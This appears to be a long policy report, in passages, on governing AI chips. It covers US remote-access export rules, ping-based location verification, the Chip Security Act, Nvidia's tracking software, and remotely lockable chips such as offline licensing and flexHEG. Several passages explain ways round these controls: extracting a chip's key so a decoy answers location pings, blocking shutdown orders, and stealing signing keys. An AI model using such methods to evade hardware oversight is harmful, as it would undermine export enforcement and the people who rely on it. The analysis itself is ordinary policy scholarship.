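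The exemption for recommender systems complicates this defense because it depends on what the customer computes. A provider relying on it must be able to tell a recommender system from a language model, and billing records won't always show the difference. Both can involve long training runs on many chips, and a company that runs a social network may well train both on the same cluster. Cautious providers may ask for technical details that the rest of the rule doesn't require. Others may accept a statement from the customer, which would make the exemption an easy way to avoid the license requirement.

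### Providers as investigators

Tracing ownership will be much of the work. The license test depends on the ultimate parent, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A provider could therefore be expected to find out about a European company's minority investor in Beijing, even though that investor would not make the company's parent Chinese. Owners often hold companies through a chain of other companies, some of them registered where the public can't look up shareholders. These checks will leave cloud companies holding information about investors who have done nothing wrong, and some of it may reach the US government in license applications.

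In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore can't escape the rule by asking no questions, but it also has reason to keep asking, with no clear point at which it has done enough. The rule covers indirect access too, so a provider whose customer resells computing has to worry about the customer's customers.

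Licensed buyers in China face a similar duty. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some chips to be exported to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use. The rule makes the Chinese recipient responsible for policing access on behalf of the US government, but the Chinese government could order it not to cooperate.

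When money-laundering rules made banks investigate customers at their own risk, many banks closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and of charities working in conflict zones, because each investigation cost more than the account earned. Regulators call this "de-risking". A cloud company could likewise turn away anyone with a Chinese investor, including many customers who don't need a license. Small providers have the most reason to do so, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over many contracts. In early December 2026 the rule was about two weeks old, and it was too soon to know whether providers were turning such customers away.

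According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave such companies remote access. If BIS acts on those assertions, operators who relied on the 2009 position could be accused of violations they had no reason to expect.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week earlier, the Treasury secretary had publicly said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported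 that the government also relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual step of publishing a draft for comment.

BIS had a reason to issue the 2026 rule quickly, since a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts before it applied. But the 2024 proposal went through public comment before anyone had to comply. The 2026 rule is already in force, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Data centers that need a license to keep existing customers must have one four weeks after that date, whether or not BIS has answered the comments.

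## Tracking where AI chips are

Export rules for AI chips depend on where each chip is, but BIS often loses track of a chip once it leaves the United States. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export. Location verification is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner claims or its license specifies. In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring it for AI chips sold abroad, and Nvidia had just announced that some foreign customers must use its tracking software.

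Smugglers clearly move AI chips, but nobody knows how many. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and through middlemen in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

*Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Each tracker follows one shipment and is useless once somebody finds it. Location verification would cover every chip of a given type for years, whether or not anyone suspects the owner.

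### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Satellite positioning doesn't work well for this purpose. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, which engineers call a ping. It works like this:

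1. Each chip holds a secret key, and the operator of the system has the matching public key and a note of where the chip should be.
2. A "landmark server", a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
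5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them going out, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is supposed to be in a Malaysian data center. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fiber, so a 10-millisecond reply rules Shenzhen out. A smuggler could use a faster radio link, but radio waves travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must still be within 1,500 km.

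The same reply doesn't distinguish a data center outside Kuala Lumpur from one in Singapore or on Sumatra, because all three lie within the circle. The circle is also usually larger than the chip's actual distance would require. Cables rarely run straight, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign, so a chip 50 km away might take 4 milliseconds to answer, which only places it within 400 km. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area to the region where their circles overlap, which is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to find a building.

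Location checks need to be more precise near the Chinese border. The Chinese city of Nanning is about 300 km from Hanoi, so to rule out Nanning, a check on a chip in Hanoi would need a reply in under 3 milliseconds, and the server would have to be close to the data center. An operator that builds a dense network of servers for such cases also learns more precisely where everyone else's chips are.

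*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and found delay-based ones the most promising. Developers have since demonstrated delay-based methods on Nvidia's H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, which supports a tracking law.

### What pings miss

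An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answers, but can't make it look closer. The key is a more serious weakness, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then load the key onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer the pings while the chip was used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

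A chip's failure to respond to a location check is also hard to interpret. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security. An official who treated every such failure as smuggling would investigate many honest companies.

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. With these limits in mind, they favor a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. They judged it more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in for checking. Pings also cost less than inspections and are easier to scale to large numbers of chips. In the 1990s, for example, the Commerce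 Department fell far behind on its checks of exported computers.

CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the system's significant shortcomings have had too little attention. It therefore advises regulators to let each company use the method it prefers at first, and to consider mandating one only after a period of testing.

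CSET recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, keep a record of where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip can go missing from the records when it changes hands. Spies would want that central record, however. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A manufacturer that profits from sales would then not control the servers, and the government would have somewhat less direct access to the daily pings.

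Third parties also have an interest in the proposed law. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and GeoComply, presents the law favorably and predicts that companies would comply with it mainly through location verification. A company that sells location checks, as GeoComply does, would gain customers from the law and from any later extension of it.

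### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. Its lead House sponsors, Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) and Bill Foster (D-Illinois), introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsored the Senate version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

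The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to none, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs it. In June Huizenga filed another version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The text of Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offers several ways to comply, including:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
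- periodic formal statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server.

The department could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. Audits suit data centers that aren't connected to the internet. American hyperscalers can use the formal statements to vouch for their own buildings abroad if they keep control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A Malaysian company would first have to persuade an American official that it was reliable. The statements would probably save large American companies the most trouble, although the bill doesn't explicitly favor them.

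The deadlines have become longer. Rehman (2026) compared the first two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and the table adds the June amendment. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training who wants the law to be stricter, suspects that industry pressure explains the delays. All periods run from enactment unless otherwise noted.

| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
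| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | Optional in the final rule, due in 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

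Under the June text, Commerce would first have to send Congress its choice of mechanisms within 210 days and publish draft rules within 270, with public consultation at each stage. That is more process than BIS allowed for its remote-access rule in November. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers had not dealt with the problem, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

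Other provisions limit the law's reach. It wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States or to chips that companies neither design nor market for AI data centers, such as a gamer's graphics card. It also wouldn't direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, kill switches, or features that confine a chip to an area.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an AI safety advocacy group's defense of the bill, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let officials disable chips remotely. But the June text states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require kill switches, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. A future Secretary who wanted to require them would have to find authority elsewhere, but this law would not prohibit it.

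### Who may keep and see the records

Under the June text, the Commerce Department may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. It may also demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the committee's March version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expected companies to have this information readily available, and estimated that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

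The protections for this record are weak. The only clause that expressly mentions confidentiality requires the Secretary to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when developing the stronger, second-stage mechanisms. It doesn't mention the record or the first-stage mechanisms. For those, the department must consult privacy and security experts, ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and work out how the rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws.

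The amendment also applies two provisions of the 2018 export control law. One keeps license applications and investigation files confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. This would protect some commercial secrets from competitors but does little to restrict how the government uses the information. The other exempts export decisions from most of the usual procedures for public comment and court review. The section sets no date for deleting a chip's history and doesn't limit the department's use of it to detecting smuggling.

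The bill's progress has depended on the defense package Congress passes every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July report reposted by Senator Banks's office, said the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defense bill because he wants the military spending.

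On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the measures needed. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to be in the final text. Negotiators had not released that text as of December 4, so nobody outside the negotiations could yet check whether the optional record, the waiver or the confidentiality clause had survived.

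### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a later interview, on November 12, in which Foster said that Nvidia's own representatives never put anything in writing but reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

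Foster sponsors the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia publicly described its Fleet Intelligence software as a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, and said it covered more than 100,000 of them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking might be infeasible, at least for Nvidia, the largest supplier.

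"Untested" is the more accurate description. Nvidia's figure mostly reflects customers who chose to run the software, so it is little guide to what would happen with a smuggler who owns the chip, controls the network and has a strong motive to cheat. Pings have been tried against such an opponent only in demonstrations and small trials, which is why CSET's testing period makes sense. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that the bill doesn't match how companies actually build, deploy and move chips.

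BIS has acted without waiting for Congress. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the agency made one kind of advance approval for foreign buyers depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips have stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based checks as one way to do this. Buyers who dislike the condition can still apply for individual licenses, but the Act would give exporters no such choice.

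### Location is not workload

A ping reveals little by itself. The chip sends back a signed random number, and the reply shows which chip answered, when, and roughly how far away it was. The server doesn't read the chip's memory, so nobody could use even a year of pings to reconstruct a chatbot conversation, a medical dataset or a line of code.

A complete record of locations and users is more sensitive than any single ping. Suppose it shows that an AI company has 30,000 H100s at a site in Norway. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, those chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 130 days. A rival who stole the record would learn the maximum computing power the company could use for training there, and new entries might reveal an expansion before the company announced it. A hostile government would have a list of sites to hack or sabotage. Semiconductor Engineering's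 *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* adds that these methods can also show when a chip is in use.

Workload data describes what a chip is doing. The most revealing kinds are training data, code and users' messages. Power use and network traffic reveal less, though they can hint at the type of work, as *Governing Through the Cloud* explained. An agency looking for smuggled chips doesn't need any workload data. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training runs might need some, and engineers are working on ways to check such limits without reading the code or data.

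Foreign chip owners would have the least say over this information. The Act would apply only to chips outside the United States, so a data center owner in Johor would report to a government she can't vote for and whose export decisions she could hardly challenge in court. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip built to report its location does other things too. Chinese regulators raised that suspicion in 2025, when they questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

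### Fleet Intelligence, from dashboard to audit

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for data center operators. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that lets customers see all their chips around the world, monitor their health and use cryptography to check that nobody has altered them. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

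On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang began testifying to Congress, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the tool's records feed audits by BIS, and cited Bloomberg's view that the overhaul departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

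The tool collects more data than a ping would. When Nvidia introduced it, the company said customers would install the software on their servers, and it would send readings to an online portal hosted by Nvidia. Those readings included power use, how busy the chips are, memory traffic, the condition of the links between chips, temperature, software settings and errors. Nvidia said the software could read this information but not change how a chip runs. None of the readings contains a customer's data or code. But power use and chip activity are the kind of signals that can distinguish training from other work, and Nvidia develops its own AI models.

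Nvidia mentioned only identity and location when it described the audits. It did not say whether neoclouds would also have to send the other readings, or how much of the submitted data BIS would see.

This is literally function creep, in which a control spreads beyond its stated purpose. Nvidia first offered the software to help operators find overheating chips, and a year later made it a source of evidence for a government agency. But Nvidia announced the change openly, and chip smuggling is a real problem. Neoclouds are also a reasonable place to look for smuggling, given the US investigation of Megaspeed in Singapore.

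The requirement seems proportionate for identity and location but not for the other readings, because knowing how hard a chip is working adds little to knowing that it is still in Malaysia. Nvidia could fix most of this problem by letting neoclouds send a separate, signed report containing only the chip's identity, its region and the time.

The way the requirement came about is harder to defend. Nvidia set it by company policy, without a law, a comment period or a way to appeal. A neocloud that objects has few other places to buy comparable chips, so the policy works almost like a regulation. The requirement also does not apply to American neoclouds or, it seems, to the hyperscalers. Nvidia runs the system itself, even though the records could show that its own customers resold chips illegally. CSET recommended an outside operator because of this conflict of interest.

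Some customers are willing to use the tool. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt it if doing so helped customers get approval to buy chips. He was more worried that the BIS rules had put honest, already vetted Malaysian customers through another layer of checks and risked "vilifying an entire region."

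### Later uses of a chip record

Several supporters of tracking already want to use it for more than stopping smuggling. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually combine location checks with the power to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Rehman wants the Commerce Department's record to be compulsory partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips. Each of these proposals may be a good idea and would need its own debate, but an up-to-date list of who has which chips would make all of them much easier to enforce.

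## Chips that can be locked or switched off remotely

The operating license that Foster wants for AI chips could be an ordinary legal document that inspectors would have to enforce. The chips could also enforce it themselves if they needed a regularly renewed license to run, a design that Sastry and colleagues described and that engineers call offline licensing. An official can learn from a ping only that a chip may have gone missing, but with offline licensing the official could stop the chip from running by not renewing its license.

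*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, calls the permission an "operating license" and presents it mainly as a way to enforce export controls. It argues that the United States could then restrict particular users instead of whole countries, and American companies would lose fewer sales. An honest buyer in a country with a smuggling problem might well prefer a chip that can be locked to no chip. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version called offline licensing the same year.

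### How a license runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips by updating their firmware. It works like this:

1. A regulator holds a secret key, and the manufacturer puts the matching public key in the chip's firmware.
2. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number and anything else the regulator asks for, such as the chip's location and purpose.
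3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
4. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is meant for it and is unused, and records the license number.
5. The chip then works normally while a counter runs down.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

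The scheme is "offline" because the owner can carry the file into a data center with no internet connection. The regulator learns whatever the application contains but nothing about the computations.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that only a permission that expires makes a reliable off-switch, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to shut down. The regulator disables the chip by not renewing the permission. A lost key or a government shutdown could also prevent renewal and disable the chip, even if the regulator didn't intend it.

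Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The owner of 20,000 chips would need about a million such licenses a year, so software would have to issue nearly all of them. Refusing a customer might then require only changing a database entry. Longer licenses would give owners more time to contest a refusal, but smugglers could also use stolen chips for longer.

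### What exists today

Companies already sell much of the necessary technology. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorized apps. Nvidia's H100 checks the signature on its firmware before starting and blocks a return to older versions. Some companies also license hardware functions. Intel, for instance, has sold server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock.

These features mostly protect an owner from outsiders. An export lock would have to hold against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have a government's resources. CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve this in 18 months to four years. Petrie thought a weaker lock, using only firmware, might take three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust.

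There is no public evidence that any AI chip on sale needs a regulator's renewal to keep running. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, quotes Nvidia as saying that neither it nor any "remote actor" can disable its chips. That may well be true, but if Petrie is right, Nvidia could add a lock to chips it has already sold within about a year, provided their owners installed the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making the warranty or easier approval of future chip purchases depend on it. Owners also rely on the manufacturer for security fixes, so few could refuse its firmware forever.

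### The power to refuse

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge raised the general problem in a 2010 paper about electricity meters, *Who Controls the Off Switch?* The Register (2010) reported that energy companies wanted "smart" meters so they could read them remotely, control supply when demand was high and move customers who didn't pay to a higher tariff. Anderson and Fuloria warned that the meters introduced a "strategic vulnerability", since hackers might use the remote controls to switch off parts of the grid. Someone attacking a country could use a switch that a company installed to collect debts, and the possible damage grows with the number of devices the switch controls.

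A meter with an off switch cuts the supply on command, so a thief with the right key could black out a city. But someone who stole an AI chip regulator's key could only sign licenses for smuggled chips, not lock other people's chips. Locking those would require disrupting the regulator until existing licenses ran out, or misusing the manufacturer's firmware key. Petrie considers it essential to protect both keys.

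Lawful refusals to renew a license are harder to guard against than theft of the licensing key. If Nvidia held the key, it could delay renewals for a cloud company that had started buying a competitor's chips. If a government agency held it, the agency could refuse a laboratory whose founder had criticized the president and cite a security concern that it couldn't discuss in public. Governments could also use licenses against other countries. The United States can already stop sales of new chips to Dutch companies, but the chips they own will keep running for years. If those chips needed weekly licenses, the United States could shut them down too during a tariff dispute, disrupting the Dutch hospitals and banks that depend on them. It might never do so, since the threat alone would give it leverage in negotiations.

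Leaving the key with the manufacturer wouldn't help much, because Nvidia has to obey American law. Petrie would keep the key away from chip makers because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license so that a thief would need more than one key. The number of required signatures also determines how easily regulators can refuse. With three regulators, the options are:

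| Signatures a license needs | Keys a thief must steal | Regulators who must refuse to lock a chip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against theft, but then one political refusal is enough to block approval. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise only if the regulators answer to different governments, because three agencies under one president would probably refuse together.

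The RAND paper also described a mechanism that needs no renewals. The manufacturer sells chips in a "fixed set", a small group that can exchange data at high speed only with each other. The buyer can't combine many sets for a very large training run, but nobody can switch the chips off later. rebuilding.tech lists both fixed sets and offline licensing as ways to enforce US export rules. Fixed sets would do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model on a few chips, but they could limit large training runs with much less risk of abuse.

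### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already restricted lawful computing on its own products for commercial reasons. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia released its RTX 3060 card with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Later that year, it extended the limit to new versions of other cards. It also sold separate processors for miners.

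No regulator had asked Nvidia to limit the card, and miners who thought the limit unfair had no one to appeal to. The limit also helped Nvidia divide its customers into two markets. However, Nvidia announced it before the card went on sale and didn't impose it on cards that people already owned, so buyers could know what they were getting. Offline licensing, by contrast, would leave a chip's owner dependent on someone else's approval long after buying the chip.

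Petrie thinks a license lock would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it wouldn't have to distinguish between workloads. The limiter is a better precedent for rules about particular workloads than for a plain off-switch. It also worked imperfectly. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a version of its driver, the software that runs the card, without the limit.

In 2022 a hacking group that had broken into Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group also leaked credentials that Nvidia had used to sign its software, and other criminals used them to disguise malware as Nvidia programs. Those credentials were for Windows software, not chip firmware. But any proposal for a chip maker to guard a key to the world's AI data centers should still take into account that the largest chip maker has lost signing keys before.

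### China and the H20

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and statements by American experts that remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

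Americans had in fact called for such controls. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a proposal a US lawmaker had made a few months earlier to require location verification and "boot restrictions", which would keep an unapproved chip from starting. CNAS had already suggested using firmware updates to add early operating licenses to exported chips. Chinese officials who read these documents had grounds to ask what was inside the H20, whatever other motives the regulator had.

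Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied within a week in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. He denied that Nvidia's chips had such features and argued that they never should. He called a kill switch a gift to hackers, a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that users couldn't control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

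Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure is sound, and it applies to a public licensing office as much as to a hidden switch. Other parts of its reply don't address what CNAS proposed. Nvidia condemned secret backdoors, but every buyer would know about an operating license, and CNAS rejected secret monitoring. Nvidia also listed medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its processors, but CNAS wanted controls primarily on data center chips, though it left room for limited controls on consumer cards if export rules ever covered them.

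Nvidia contrasted kill switches with software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". That contrast looks weaker now that the company is requiring foreign neoclouds to run its tracking software.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after Chinese officials urged companies in August to avoid the chip. The backdoor allegation can't explain the whole drop, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and may have welcomed a reason to turn them away from Nvidia. But Nvidia couldn't easily prove its denial to buyers, because much of its firmware is secret.

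### Rules that need several signatures

An open design would let such a buyer check for hidden controls. Openness is part of the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funder. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlined an early version, in which chips would check their own compliance with rules that several parties set together.

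In a flexHEG device, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", which can see the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip. That mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Outsiders could inspect the designs and the code.

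In the weaker version, owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove things about their work, such as that training a model took less than a given amount of compute. They could decline to, though a government might punish them for it. This version gives officials no new way to stop a chip. In the stronger version, the processor blocks any computation that breaks a rule, such as a training run above a limit. It checks this on the device, so it doesn't need to send anyone the owner's code or data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips.

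Their main answer is to divide that power among governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a procedure along these lines:

- A small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, and the manufacturer installs their public keys when it assembles the device.
- The device accepts a new rule only if every approver has signed it.
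- Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that owners have to install the current version.
- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Without the last provision, majority extension, a single state could threaten to let every flexHEG chip in the world lock up unless the others made concessions. Even with it, two of three approvers could together make a similar threat against the third. Requiring only one signature for an extension would prevent this, but a state could then keep older, looser rules in force for itself after agreeing to stricter ones.

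FlexHEG rules would generally be the same for everyone, which makes it harder to single out a critic than under a licensing scheme. Governments could still write a rule that looks neutral but targets a particular group. Aarne and Petrie give the example of states voting to slow down a type of chip that one other country mainly uses, and they expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason. A veto would protect governments, but not a dissident or a small company that all the approvers were willing to restrict.

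Aarne and Petrie suggest a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, chips in small clusters could always run anything, and chips in larger ones could always run work that the authorities had once approved as safe, even after the current rules expired. This would be the most valuable safeguard for individuals, but it is technically very difficult, and Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of the chips may have to do without it.

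Open designs also don't enable a chip to detect its user's purpose. A program that searches for security flaws does much the same computation whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule enforced on the chip would have to allow both uses or block both, so governments that wanted to stop hackers would be tempted to license particular users, which would give them the power to discriminate.

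### What engineers have built

FlexHEG is still mostly a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices "conceptual". Some related pieces exist:

- In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated a way to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model with the security module of an Intel processor, according to Fist (2024).
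- Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from the outside.
- Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab, are working on trustworthy records of how developers trained a model, using security features that processors already have.

None of these is a sealed AI chip that follows rules signed by several governments. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) is also only a design. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks inside future AI chips, each checking separately for permission. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for research on designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, not for mass production.

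Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. It would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers started until that work depended on chips with flexHEG. Firmware changes would be much faster, but harder for auditors to check on a chip whose design is secret. A government that decided in a hurry that it needed a lock would therefore probably get one that a single regulator controlled and outsiders couldn't inspect.

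## Export licenses as political leverage

Officials in Washington decide whether a company may export an AI chip, though nobody there can yet switch the chip off remotely once it is abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security can grant a license, refuse it, delay its answer or attach conditions, and the law exempts most of its decisions from public comment and court review. Under President Trump, the government has used this discretion in two unprecedented ways. In 2025 it asked chip makers for a share of their revenue from sales to China. In June 2026 it made Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, withdraw its two most advanced models.

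### A price for selling to China

In April 2025, the US government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. It used "is-informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it now needs a license for particular exports. The government later agreed to let sales resume. Soon after that, in early August, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and days later both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang bargained him down (Fortune, 2025). Trump also called the H20 "obsolete".

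In December Trump announced a similar arrangement for Nvidia's H200, this time at 25%. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. Its TPP is about 15,800, the same as an H100's, while the H20's is roughly 2,400.

The two charges took different legal forms. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected to receive the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. The 25% charge relies on a BIS rule and a presidential proclamation, both from January 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the two fit together:

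1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia can't simply ship them to China from there, because only exports from the United States qualify for the new case-by-case review. As Covington (2026), a law firm, points out, BIS still presumes that it will deny a license for shipments from anywhere else.
2. Nvidia therefore brings the chips into the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that they don't exceed the permitted performance.
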